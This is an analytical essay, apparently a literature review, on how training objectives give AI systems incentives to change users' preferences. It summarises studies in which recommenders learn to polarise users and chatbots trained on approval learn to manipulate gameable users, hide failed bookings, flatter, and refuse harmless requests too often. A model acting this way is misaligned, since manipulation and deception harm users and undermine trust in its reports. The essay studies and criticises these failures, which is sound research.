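Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward, because everything is judged by a single standard. If the AI gets that standard wrong, the actual Bob's protests won't lower its score. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes agree offers some protection, but if they rarely do, the AI has little it can act on. It then becomes conservative for much the same reason as under unanimous improvement.

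### Telling a change of mind from noise

Even a designer with a settled view of which preference changes are legitimate would have to recognise them in data. *Moral Change or Noise?* shows how difficult this is. Researchers from Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including number of dependent children, years of life they would gain and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

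On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so more often when the choice was difficult and when they considered more features. The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just noise, because it is related to how people deliberated.

That conclusion seems too strong, because random noise would make even someone with fixed preferences change their answers more often on difficult choices. Suppose such a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the two patients' rewards differ by 3, the person picks the better-rated one about 95% of the time, and two answers to the same question will differ about 9% of the time. If the rewards differ by only 0.5, two answers will differ about 47% of the time.

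The changes over time are better evidence. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They also divided people by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. A model trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people below the middle on both measures than for the 147 above the middle on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

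Noise alone could explain those gaps, since random answers can't be predicted reliably. But the errors for the less stable group also grew with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of four tests. Steady noise would have kept the error rate constant, so something was changing in these people over about two weeks, though it could have been their attention rather than their values.

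Choice data alone can't show why a person's answers changed. Suppose two people each answer a repeated question ten times, choosing patient A six times and patient B four times. Both get a stability score of 0.6. If the first person chose A in the first six answers and B in the last four, her preference has probably changed lastingly. If the second person's answers alternate irregularly, he is probably unsure or careless. The order of the answers helps separate lasting change from noise, but it doesn't show whether the first person thought harder about the patients or got tired and started looking at only one feature.

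The researchers found this ambiguity. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered. An AI should ignore a change caused by fatigue but follow one that reflects a clearer view. Others kept using many features and changing their answers, either because they hadn't yet formed a view or because they judged each case afresh. The researchers therefore want future studies to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons would help in the kidney case, where nobody was trying to change the participants. They would help less with Influenced Bob, because the AI would have supplied most of his reasons.

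The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and the changes that matter most in a life usually take longer than two weeks. But their answers shifted without an AI trying to persuade them. If one in ten of a user's answers changed after two weeks with an assistant, that alone wouldn't show that the assistant had influenced them. To find out, a company would have to compare its users with similar people who hadn't used the assistant.

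## Do today's systems show these failures?

Companies train systems on clicks, ratings or comparisons, and rarely choose one of these objectives explicitly. The objective a system ends up resembling depends on who gives the feedback and when. Carroll and colleagues use these two factors to match common training methods to objectives.

### Matching training methods to objectives

| Training method | Whose evaluations count | Closest objective |
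|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement | the user at the moment of each click | real-time reward |
| Recommender that maximises the next click | the user now | myopic reward |
| Chatbot trained on the sum of ratings from every turn | the user at each turn | real-time reward |
| Chatbot trained on one rating of the whole conversation | the user at the end | final reward |
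| Chatbot trained on comparisons of single responses (standard RLHF) | a rater who has just read the response | final reward if each word fragment is a step, myopic reward if each response is |
| Chatbot trained on a reward model learned once, then optimised over long conversations | the user when the company learned the model | initial reward |

These matches rest on three assumptions. The first is that the system's data reveal which self is giving the feedback. A feed, for example, would have to distinguish natural Bob from influenced Bob by his viewing history. The second, needed because companies pool data from many users, is that people with the same self change in the same ways. The third is that training covers the selves and situations the system will meet later.

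If the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the evaluations of different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare this to privileged reward, except that the privileged self may not be any real person's. They doubt that an accidental mixture would balance a person's selves correctly, so they consider their matches favourable to current methods.

Standard RLHF often uses paid raters instead of the chatbot's users. The chatbot then has an incentive to influence the raters, which affects users only to the extent that the same tactics work on them. A rater also moves on after each comparison, while a user may return every day for years.

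### Recommenders that learn to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has some probability of clicking on articles from each source. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises the probability that users click on their own side's articles, up to 75%.

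The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. If those chances stayed the same, showing 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. If seeing ten right-wing articles raised the 40% chance to 75%, showing those ten first would earn one click on average, and the remaining 20 left-wing articles would earn 15, for a total of 16.

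The trained recommender used this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and mostly left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated users who were not in its training data the same way. It couldn't polarise the centrist, so it recommended articles that matched that user's tastes.

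The learning algorithm gained little reward by polarising people. A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Yet the learning algorithm settled on polarisation each time the researchers retrained it. In this simulation, at least, a company could have avoided the polarising strategy without losing much reward.

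Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation can't show how common such effects are. They based the effect partly on a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats moved slightly left, though that change was too small to rule out chance.

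### Do real feeds change what people think?

Two large experiments during the 2020 US election changed people's social media feeds and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms but did not become more or less polarised. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and eight measures of attitudes stayed the same.

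These results are evidence against large effects on adults' politics within a few months. But the participants had already been using algorithmic feeds, often for years, so removing the algorithm would reveal its influence only if that influence wore off.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks became more conservative on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. Neither switch changed which party people identified with.

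This is better evidence of lasting influence than the simulations provide, but it doesn't show that the algorithm increased engagement by changing people. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they already attracted attention. To find an influence incentive like the one in Bob's case, we would also need to know whether the change made people more engaged.

### Training a chatbot on approval

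*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation. The researchers started with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

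| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | supporting a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | to encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | not mentioning the error | to claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful step | the user taking it and enjoying the result | to leave out the risks |
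| Political questions | agreeing with the user | to agree even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic, except in some of the advice cases. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Only the advice case closely resembles the AI changing Bob so that he gives higher scores later, and the researchers admit that the advice set-up is unrealistic. The therapy and political users already wanted what the chatbot learned to give them, so those cases are closer to the myopic AI that keeps showing videos to a Bob who arrived as a believer. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than one or two steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow campaigns to change someone.

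The study shows that the chatbot can treat users differently. The researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Some simple arithmetic explains why rarity is poor protection. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone harmful replies changes the average score by

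$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96.$$

Giving them only to gameable users raises it by $0.02$. The gain shrinks as gameable users become rarer, but it never becomes a loss as long as the chatbot can recognise them. In the experiment, the chatbot recognised them from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

Two safeguards gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. With this filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

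Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data could improve a chatbot's scores while leaving its harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on those scores would think the safety data had worked.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test the chatbots on real users. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. Those evaluators were real people, but the models changed what they believed about an answer rather than what they wanted.

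### Sycophancy in a released product

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, was a known problem well before companies trained heavily on users' own ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. In human preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. This suggested that RLHF contributed to the problem, although models may also learn sycophancy from the text they are first trained on.

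In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but it did well when OpenAI tried it on users.

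In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. As with clickbait, planning further ahead would help if people came to resent the flattery, but not if they came to depend on it.

The episode is good evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour in a real product. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself. The update was also live too briefly for us to learn much about lasting changes in people's preferences. Many users complained within days, so it hadn't made everyone easier to satisfy.

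### Optimising for engagement

Meta has optimised chatbots for engagement more openly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two responses. The team also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples.

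Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of real users' engagement by 2.9%, even though the reward model trained on users' conversations favoured its responses about 71% of the time, instead of the usual 50% to 65%. The team concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model. The team now aims for scores of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

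So optimising harder for an estimate of what people like can produce something they like less. Here the estimate failed before the chatbot could change people to fit it. The seven successes don't show that people changed either, because users may have talked more to the later versions simply because they enjoyed them more. But the team also used these trials to judge new versions. If a version kept people talking by making them more dependent on it, the team would see the same rise in engagement.

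The project also provides a small test of whether a reward model goes out of date if it isn't retrained. A model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in the September batch, but only 57.2% in a batch from October. A company that kept optimising its AI against the September model would soon have been relying on a poor predictor of raters' choices.

This probably happened because the newer batches contained new kinds of conversation and response, not because the raters had changed their minds. A later model, trained on batches up to December, predicted 74.2% of choices in both the September and December batches. One model would have had trouble predicting both if raters had reversed their preferences in between. Meta's regular retraining fixes the problem of new kinds of conversation and response, but it wouldn't fix lock-in.

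### What sycophancy does to people

Sycophancy can change how people judge their own behaviour after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on questions about personal matters and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong and been told that they were. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

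In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

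Those higher ratings give a company that trains on approval a reason to keep its chatbot sycophantic. But the researchers measured people's views immediately afterwards, and a judgement about one argument isn't a lasting preference. Part of the difference between the groups may also come from the other chatbot challenging people, rather than from the sycophantic one agreeing with them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both limitations. Its three-week trial randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

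Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on three of the trial's four main outcomes, which were how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The fourth was whether they would rather take personal problems to the chatbot or to friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group.

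That need not be a change of preference. Each group compared its own chatbot with friends and family, and the chatbots were different, so one group may have liked its chatbot more without any change in what its members want. The smaller gap also appeared early in the trial and then persisted, which fits that explanation as well as it fits a gradual change in preferences.

A secondary result is more suggestive. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Both groups were rating the same kind of thing, so the sycophantic chatbot may have raised its users' standard for other people. But the difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory.

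Their results also complicate the earlier finding about conflicts. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with one with the neutral chatbot, didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

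Many people want sycophancy from the start. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval can make it sycophantic by satisfying this existing preference, without changing what anyone wants.

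### How persuasive are these systems?

An AI's incentive to influence people matters more if the AI is good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In the dynamic-reward model, greater persuasive power may let an AI bring about more of a person's possible selves, and with less effort.

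We can't tell from a system's skill at persuasion whether it will use that skill unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far it succeeds in changing people's beliefs and behaviour. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, and some of the decisions have real stakes. A model that flatters people clumsily could score high on the first measure and low on the second, while a skilled persuader may rarely manipulate unless its training rewards it.

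### Are any systems too cautious?

Chatbots that refuse harmless requests look like evidence of excessive conservatism. In some of Meta's tests of its chatbot characters, the false refusal rate peaked at over 30% and later fell to around 20%. On conversations from real users, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

But Nie and colleagues attribute the problem to over-cautious safety tuning. A chatbot that refuses to play a villain because the request resembles a dangerous one isn't trying to avoid changing the user's preferences, so such refusals don't show whether protecting users from influence makes an AI useless.

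The neutral chatbot in the sycophancy trials is slightly more relevant. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people got less emotional support from it than from the sycophantic one, but rated the practical information from both about equally. This suggests that an assistant can stop affirming people and still be useful, though they lose some comfort they value. But the neutral chatbot still gave people new perspectives, so it was far less restricted than an AI that may not influence anyone. The model also tended to use approving language by default, so the researchers had to remove it in a second step.

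We could test for excessive conservatism directly by giving an assistant pairs of equally safe requests that differ only in whether helping would change the user. One user might ask for a vegetable recipe and another for help learning to like vegetables. The assistant would be excessively conservative if it helped the first but told the second that it shouldn't influence their tastes.

### The experiment that would connect training to lasting change

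There is little evidence that an AI's training objective leads it to change people, because most experiments test only part of that process. Ibrahim and colleagues changed a chatbot's instructions without retraining it, so their results can't show the effects of a training objective. Williams and colleagues changed the training, but their users were simulated.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest comparing a recommender's choices with those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences. If the choices differ in at least one situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence. Researchers can create that world in a simulation but not with real users.

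In a rougher test, researchers would train two otherwise identical chatbots, one on ratings of single responses and the other on how much people use it over several months. They would randomly assign people to one of the chatbots or to neither. Before, during and some months after the trial, they would ask everyone the same questions about what they want. The group without a chatbot would show how much people's answers shift anyway, as they did in the kidney study.

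If the chatbot trained on long-term use changed people's wants more, the difference in training would be the most likely explanation. The researchers would then have to check whether people used the chatbot more because their wants had changed. The later questions would show whether the change lasted after people stopped using the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying their chatbots to real users would have been very costly and might have been unethical, and a longer trial would make both problems worse. But companies already randomly assign users to different versions of their products, as Meta did for a week at a time. They could learn a good deal by asking some of those users what they want and asking again months later.

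## Which designs try to avoid all three failures, and what do they give up?

Developers can't wait for a long trial, because people are already using their systems. Some researchers and companies have therefore looked for designs that don't maximise any one self's scores. These designs fit the AI to a role, limit how far it may change people, make it ask before acting, or give it written rules about persuasion.

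Bob, Derek and Diana are a useful test of each design. Most people would want the AI to leave natural Bob alone and not to talk Derek into writing poetry he would hate. People disagree about whether it should nudge Diana off the couch. Her scores match Bob's, so a design that treats the two differently must use something other than the scores.

### Fitting the AI to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because they come from people's values and reasons. Someone may want a quiet flat because she is writing a book, and stop caring about noise once she finishes it. When preferences change, or conflict between situations, the AI can no longer rely on them to decide what to do. The paper proposes aligning each AI with the standards that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal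 of a good assistant.

This is closer to current practice than it sounds. In RLHF, raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, is harmless or follows the instructions, rather than whether they would enjoy it. A rater who dislikes poetry, for example, can still judge whether a poem fits the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these judgements as evidence about a standard.

Their good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of doing harm.

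Roles can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A personal trainer's job includes getting reluctant people to exercise, but a news service's job doesn't include showing people fabricated plots. The trainer could suggest a short walk and drop the idea if Diana refused. The standards of the job would also restrain the trainer with a client recovering from an eating disorder, because a competent trainer watches for compulsive exercise.

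A good assistant might suggest that Derek write every morning for a month before quitting his job. If he still wanted to be a poet after that, the assistant would help him, even though he might end up miserable. A design that respects his choice can't guarantee that he will be glad he made it.

Under this approach the present self usually decides, within limits that other people have set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate those limits. But the results in these examples depend largely on the requirement not to manipulate or restrict people, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle what counts as manipulation. Teachers and doctors have long-established norms, but AI companions have hardly any. A society that fixes norms for AI companions too early risks lock-in.

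The paper also considers a technical safeguard. Suppose an AI's reward depends on its context $c$, such as the user's current instruction, and it maximises the total over time:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

This AI has a reason to steer users towards instructions that are easy to satisfy, just as an AI maximising real-time reward changes people so that they give high scores. A possible remedy is for the AI to have a preference between two courses of events only if the contexts change in the same way and at the same times in both.

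We can apply this to Bob by treating his current self as the context. Over three steps there are eight possible sequences of actions. The AI can compare two of them only if Bob is the same self at each step in both, which rules out four sequences. The remaining four include doing nothing throughout and showing conspiracy theories every time. The AI therefore has no reason to choose either converting Bob or leaving him alone, so it would still need a separate rule against converting him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

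The paper on role-based norms makes a mainly philosophical case and describes itself as a critical review and research agenda. *Constructive Alignment* objects that most work in this area, including that paper, still focuses on which values an AI should aim at and neglects how people form values while using it. It makes a related complaint about full-stack alignment, a programme that extends norms and roles to organisations and institutions. That programme describes what coherence between these levels would look like but provides no method of training or control to produce it.

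### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, starts from three axioms. Preferences are layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They change over a lifetime and with hunger or stress. People construct them through interaction, including with AI. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern an AI's influence on preferences, since they can't eliminate it.

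Their model extends the dynamic-reward model:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's layered preferences, $b$ their beliefs, $a$ the AI's action and $m$ the structure of the interaction, such as how an app frames options or asks for feedback. Separating $m$ from $a$ matters because an endless feed can influence people through its layout, whatever items it recommends. The model also separates $b$ from $\theta$, which makes it possible to distinguish a mistake about facts from a change of values.

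The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five conditions. The last three columns apply these conditions to our cases, assuming that the AI keeps influencing each person until the end:

| Condition | What it requires | Converting natural Bob | Talking Derek into poetry | Nudging tired Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | limited conflict between layers of preference | passes if all his layers change together | probably fails, since he hates fulfilling his ambition | probably passes |
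| Reflective endorsement | little regret at the end | passes | fails | passes |
| Bounded influence | limited size and speed of change | depends on the limits | depends on the limits | same as Bob |
| Epistemic integrity | no growth in factual errors that shape preferences | fails | passes if the AI is honest | passes |
| Empowerment | protection of future options when the AI is unsure what someone wants | probably fails | favours trying poetry first | probably passes |

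Together, the conditions protect Bob and Derek and may allow the AI to nudge Diana. Bob's and Diana's cases differ most clearly in epistemic integrity, because his conversion relies on false beliefs and hers doesn't. Critics of the original Bob and Diana comparison might ask for a richer model of this kind.

Each condition has gaps, though. Epistemic integrity requires that a person's expected error doesn't grow from one step to the next. If Bob arrives as a complete believer, an AI that keeps him that way meets the condition, because his error stays the same. If another website is misleading natural Bob, the AI violates the condition even by doing nothing. It must then correct him, which the ban on influence would forbid. If it can't correct him, the condition rules out every policy.

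Reflective endorsement uses the final self's judgement, so, as under final reward, the AI could win Derek's approval by keeping him a poet until the last step and then stopping. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead. That would help Derek, who would object throughout his time as a poet, but not Bob, who approves as soon as he becomes a believer.

Aiming for inner coherence can lead an AI to make the wrong change. Suppose Alice values her health but craves burgers, so two layers of her preferences conflict. The assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her enjoy healthier food or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. A formula that measures only the conflict scores both as equally good.

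Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between them. The AI must keep this distance below one limit at every moment, and the sum of the distances below another. The baseline could be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be a human tutor, so that the AI isn't rewarded for merely being better than no tutor.

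As written, the formula averages a person's possible futures before comparing them. Suppose a user is at 0 on a political scale from −1 to 1 and would stay there under the baseline. A feed pushes the user all the way to one end or the other at random, with equal probability. The average of the two futures is 0, so the formula measures no influence. The ban on influence would detect the change because it compares the probabilities of the different selves.

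Designers also have to choose the baseline, the distance measure, the tolerances and the way to measure factual error. *Constructive Alignment* calls its conditions "meta-preferences", but it proposes them itself rather than collecting them from users. It accepts that they aren't uniquely correct, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone already caught in addiction or violence.

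The final self's preferences count through endorsement and the baseline self's through the limits on change, and designers decide how much each matters. Tight limits lead to excessive conservatism, while loose ones permit manipulation. The paper presents good evidence from psychology that preferences change and that interaction shapes them, but no experiment in which an AI trained under these conditions treated people better.

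### Making the AI ask

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes building AI systems that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which the person and the AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI learns about it from what the person says and does.

Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she would score a new meal plan at 10 and a 40% chance that she would score it at −10. Going ahead has an expected value of

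$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and Alice answers accurately, it goes ahead only when she wants the plan, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Asking is therefore best unless the question costs more than 4 points of annoyance. For the same reason, the assistant has an incentive to let her stop it.

This is a good answer to excessive conservatism, because an AI that is unsure whether help is welcome can ask instead of withholding it. But the calculation relies on Alice having one reward function for the AI to discover, and Bob has two. Suppose an AI scores all ten steps by whatever Bob tells it. If it asks natural Bob, the highest total it can get is 100, for doing nothing. If it shows him one video before asking, and then keeps showing them, influenced Bob's answer makes the total 1,000, so the AI has a reason to delay its question.

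A strict assistance game avoids this by assuming that Bob's true reward function is fixed. If the AI knows that a video changes his answers, it won't treat the answers he gives after watching it as reliable evidence of what he originally wanted. But if the AI's target is what he originally wanted, it is optimizing his initial reward, which risks lock-in. An AI that is uncertain about a self's scores still needs a way to choose which self's scores to use.

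Russell, who co-wrote the dynamic-reward paper, recognises the problem of preference change. In *Human Compatible* he suggests learning people's preferences about the processes that change those preferences. He focuses on processes because someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and mostly needs help acting on that preference.

Bob might be willing to let books and open argument change him, but not an endless feed. Diana might accept reminders that she can mute. Derek might want to meet working poets but not want a daily pep talk. Knowing this would help an assistant, although such meta-preferences can be influenced too.

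Asking people what they prefer is also a way of influencing them. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent mortality rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options.

Making a choice can change what someone wants. People often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their initial preferences were weak. This is a problem for an AI that asks people what they want when it is unsure, since its uncertainty may come from theirs. If it asks Taylor to choose between cooking and teaching, it may help create the preference it then records. And if a trainer asks Diana every evening, when she is tired, whether she would like to exercise, the trainer is also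 nudging her.

The AI can still reasonably ask people what they prefer, because acting without asking influences them too. But it should give less weight to an answer that changes with the wording, and it can't assume that a long series of questions leaves people's preferences unchanged.

### Judging a change without undergoing it

People could instead judge a forecast of how the AI would change them. Developers would train a model to predict how a person's preferences respond to the AI's behaviour. Before Bob saw any videos, he or someone else could examine the predicted change and reject it, without having to watch the videos that would cause it.

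This improves on asking Bob after the videos have already changed his standards. It could also improve on penalising every departure from a baseline, because the judge could approve changes that seem beneficial. For instance, if a pupil were forecast to come to love maths, her parents could approve the change.

The result still depends on who judges. Natural Bob would reject the forecast that he will become a believer. If he arrives as a believer, he might reject the forecast that he will stop being one, and so lock himself in. Derek already knows that poetry may not make him happy, so a forecast of misery might not change his mind. Tired Diana knows she will be glad of the exercise and still doesn't want to move. A panel of other people would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would give strangers authority over what Bob, Derek and Diana become.

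The forecasts also have to be accurate, at least about the changes that matter. In the 2022 recommender simulation, the learned model greatly understated the unpenalised recommender's harm. An AI that searches for plans with attractive forecasts will tend to find plans whose forecasts are wrong, much as Meta's chatbot overfitted to its reward model.

Collecting enough data would be difficult, and a person may need special tools to understand a predicted change in complex beliefs. The extra step would also slow training. It seems most practical for slow, important changes, such as those a year of tutoring might bring, and least practical for thousands of small recommendations.

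### Writing rules about influence

Companies already give their models written rules on how they may influence people. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 says the company won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". OpenAI also promises to be transparent about the important rules behind the models' behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

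Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, deals more explicitly with what people would want over time. It tells Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and not to flatter them or optimise for engagement. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, as when a user asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

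The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules also discourages models from promoting isolation or emotional reliance. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts, respecting user freedom and behaving safely. Roughly, OpenAI's text gives more authority to what a person wants now, while Anthropic's also gives weight to what the person would want on reflection, which may be hard to identify.

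Both companies' rules would forbid an assistant from secretly steering natural Bob towards conspiracy theories. If he already believed them and asked about one, an assistant following the rules would discuss it honestly without inventing support for it. It could help Derek think through life as a poet but shouldn't pressure him. For Diana, respect for her choice favours leaving her alone, while concern for her long-term well-being favours at least a suggestion. The rules leave that decision to the model's judgement.

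A developer's instructions may settle it. For example, a fitness company could tell the model to encourage reluctant users. OpenAI says most of the Model Spec is guidelines that users and developers can override, so only rules that a developer can't override protect people from a developer who wants to influence them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also varies the rules by age, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. This accounts for some users' preferences still being in formation, but an age limit is crude, and a model that follows the teen rules still has to choose which of a 15-year-old's new interests to encourage.

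Another limitation of rules about means is that permitted means can add up to a large change. Suppose an assistant tells Bob only true stories, but chooses ones in which governments deceived the public. Every answer could pass a fact-check while Bob became steadily more inclined to believe in plots that don't exist. To catch this, the company would have to review months of conversations and check what the assistant left out.

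Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's published Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o, though this is only one episode.

A broader test, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), also found gaps in compliance, of up to 20% across providers. It checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, using AI models both to write the test prompts and to judge the answers. Tests of this kind can show whether a model flatters someone in a given answer, but not whether a year of compliant answers changes what that person wants.

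Written rules are still the most developed of these approaches in practice, because companies can apply them to general-purpose chatbots now and outsiders can check some of the results. But they give up any formal guarantee about how people will change, and they leave much of the decision about whose judgement counts to the company that writes the rules.

### Is acceptable behaviour enough?

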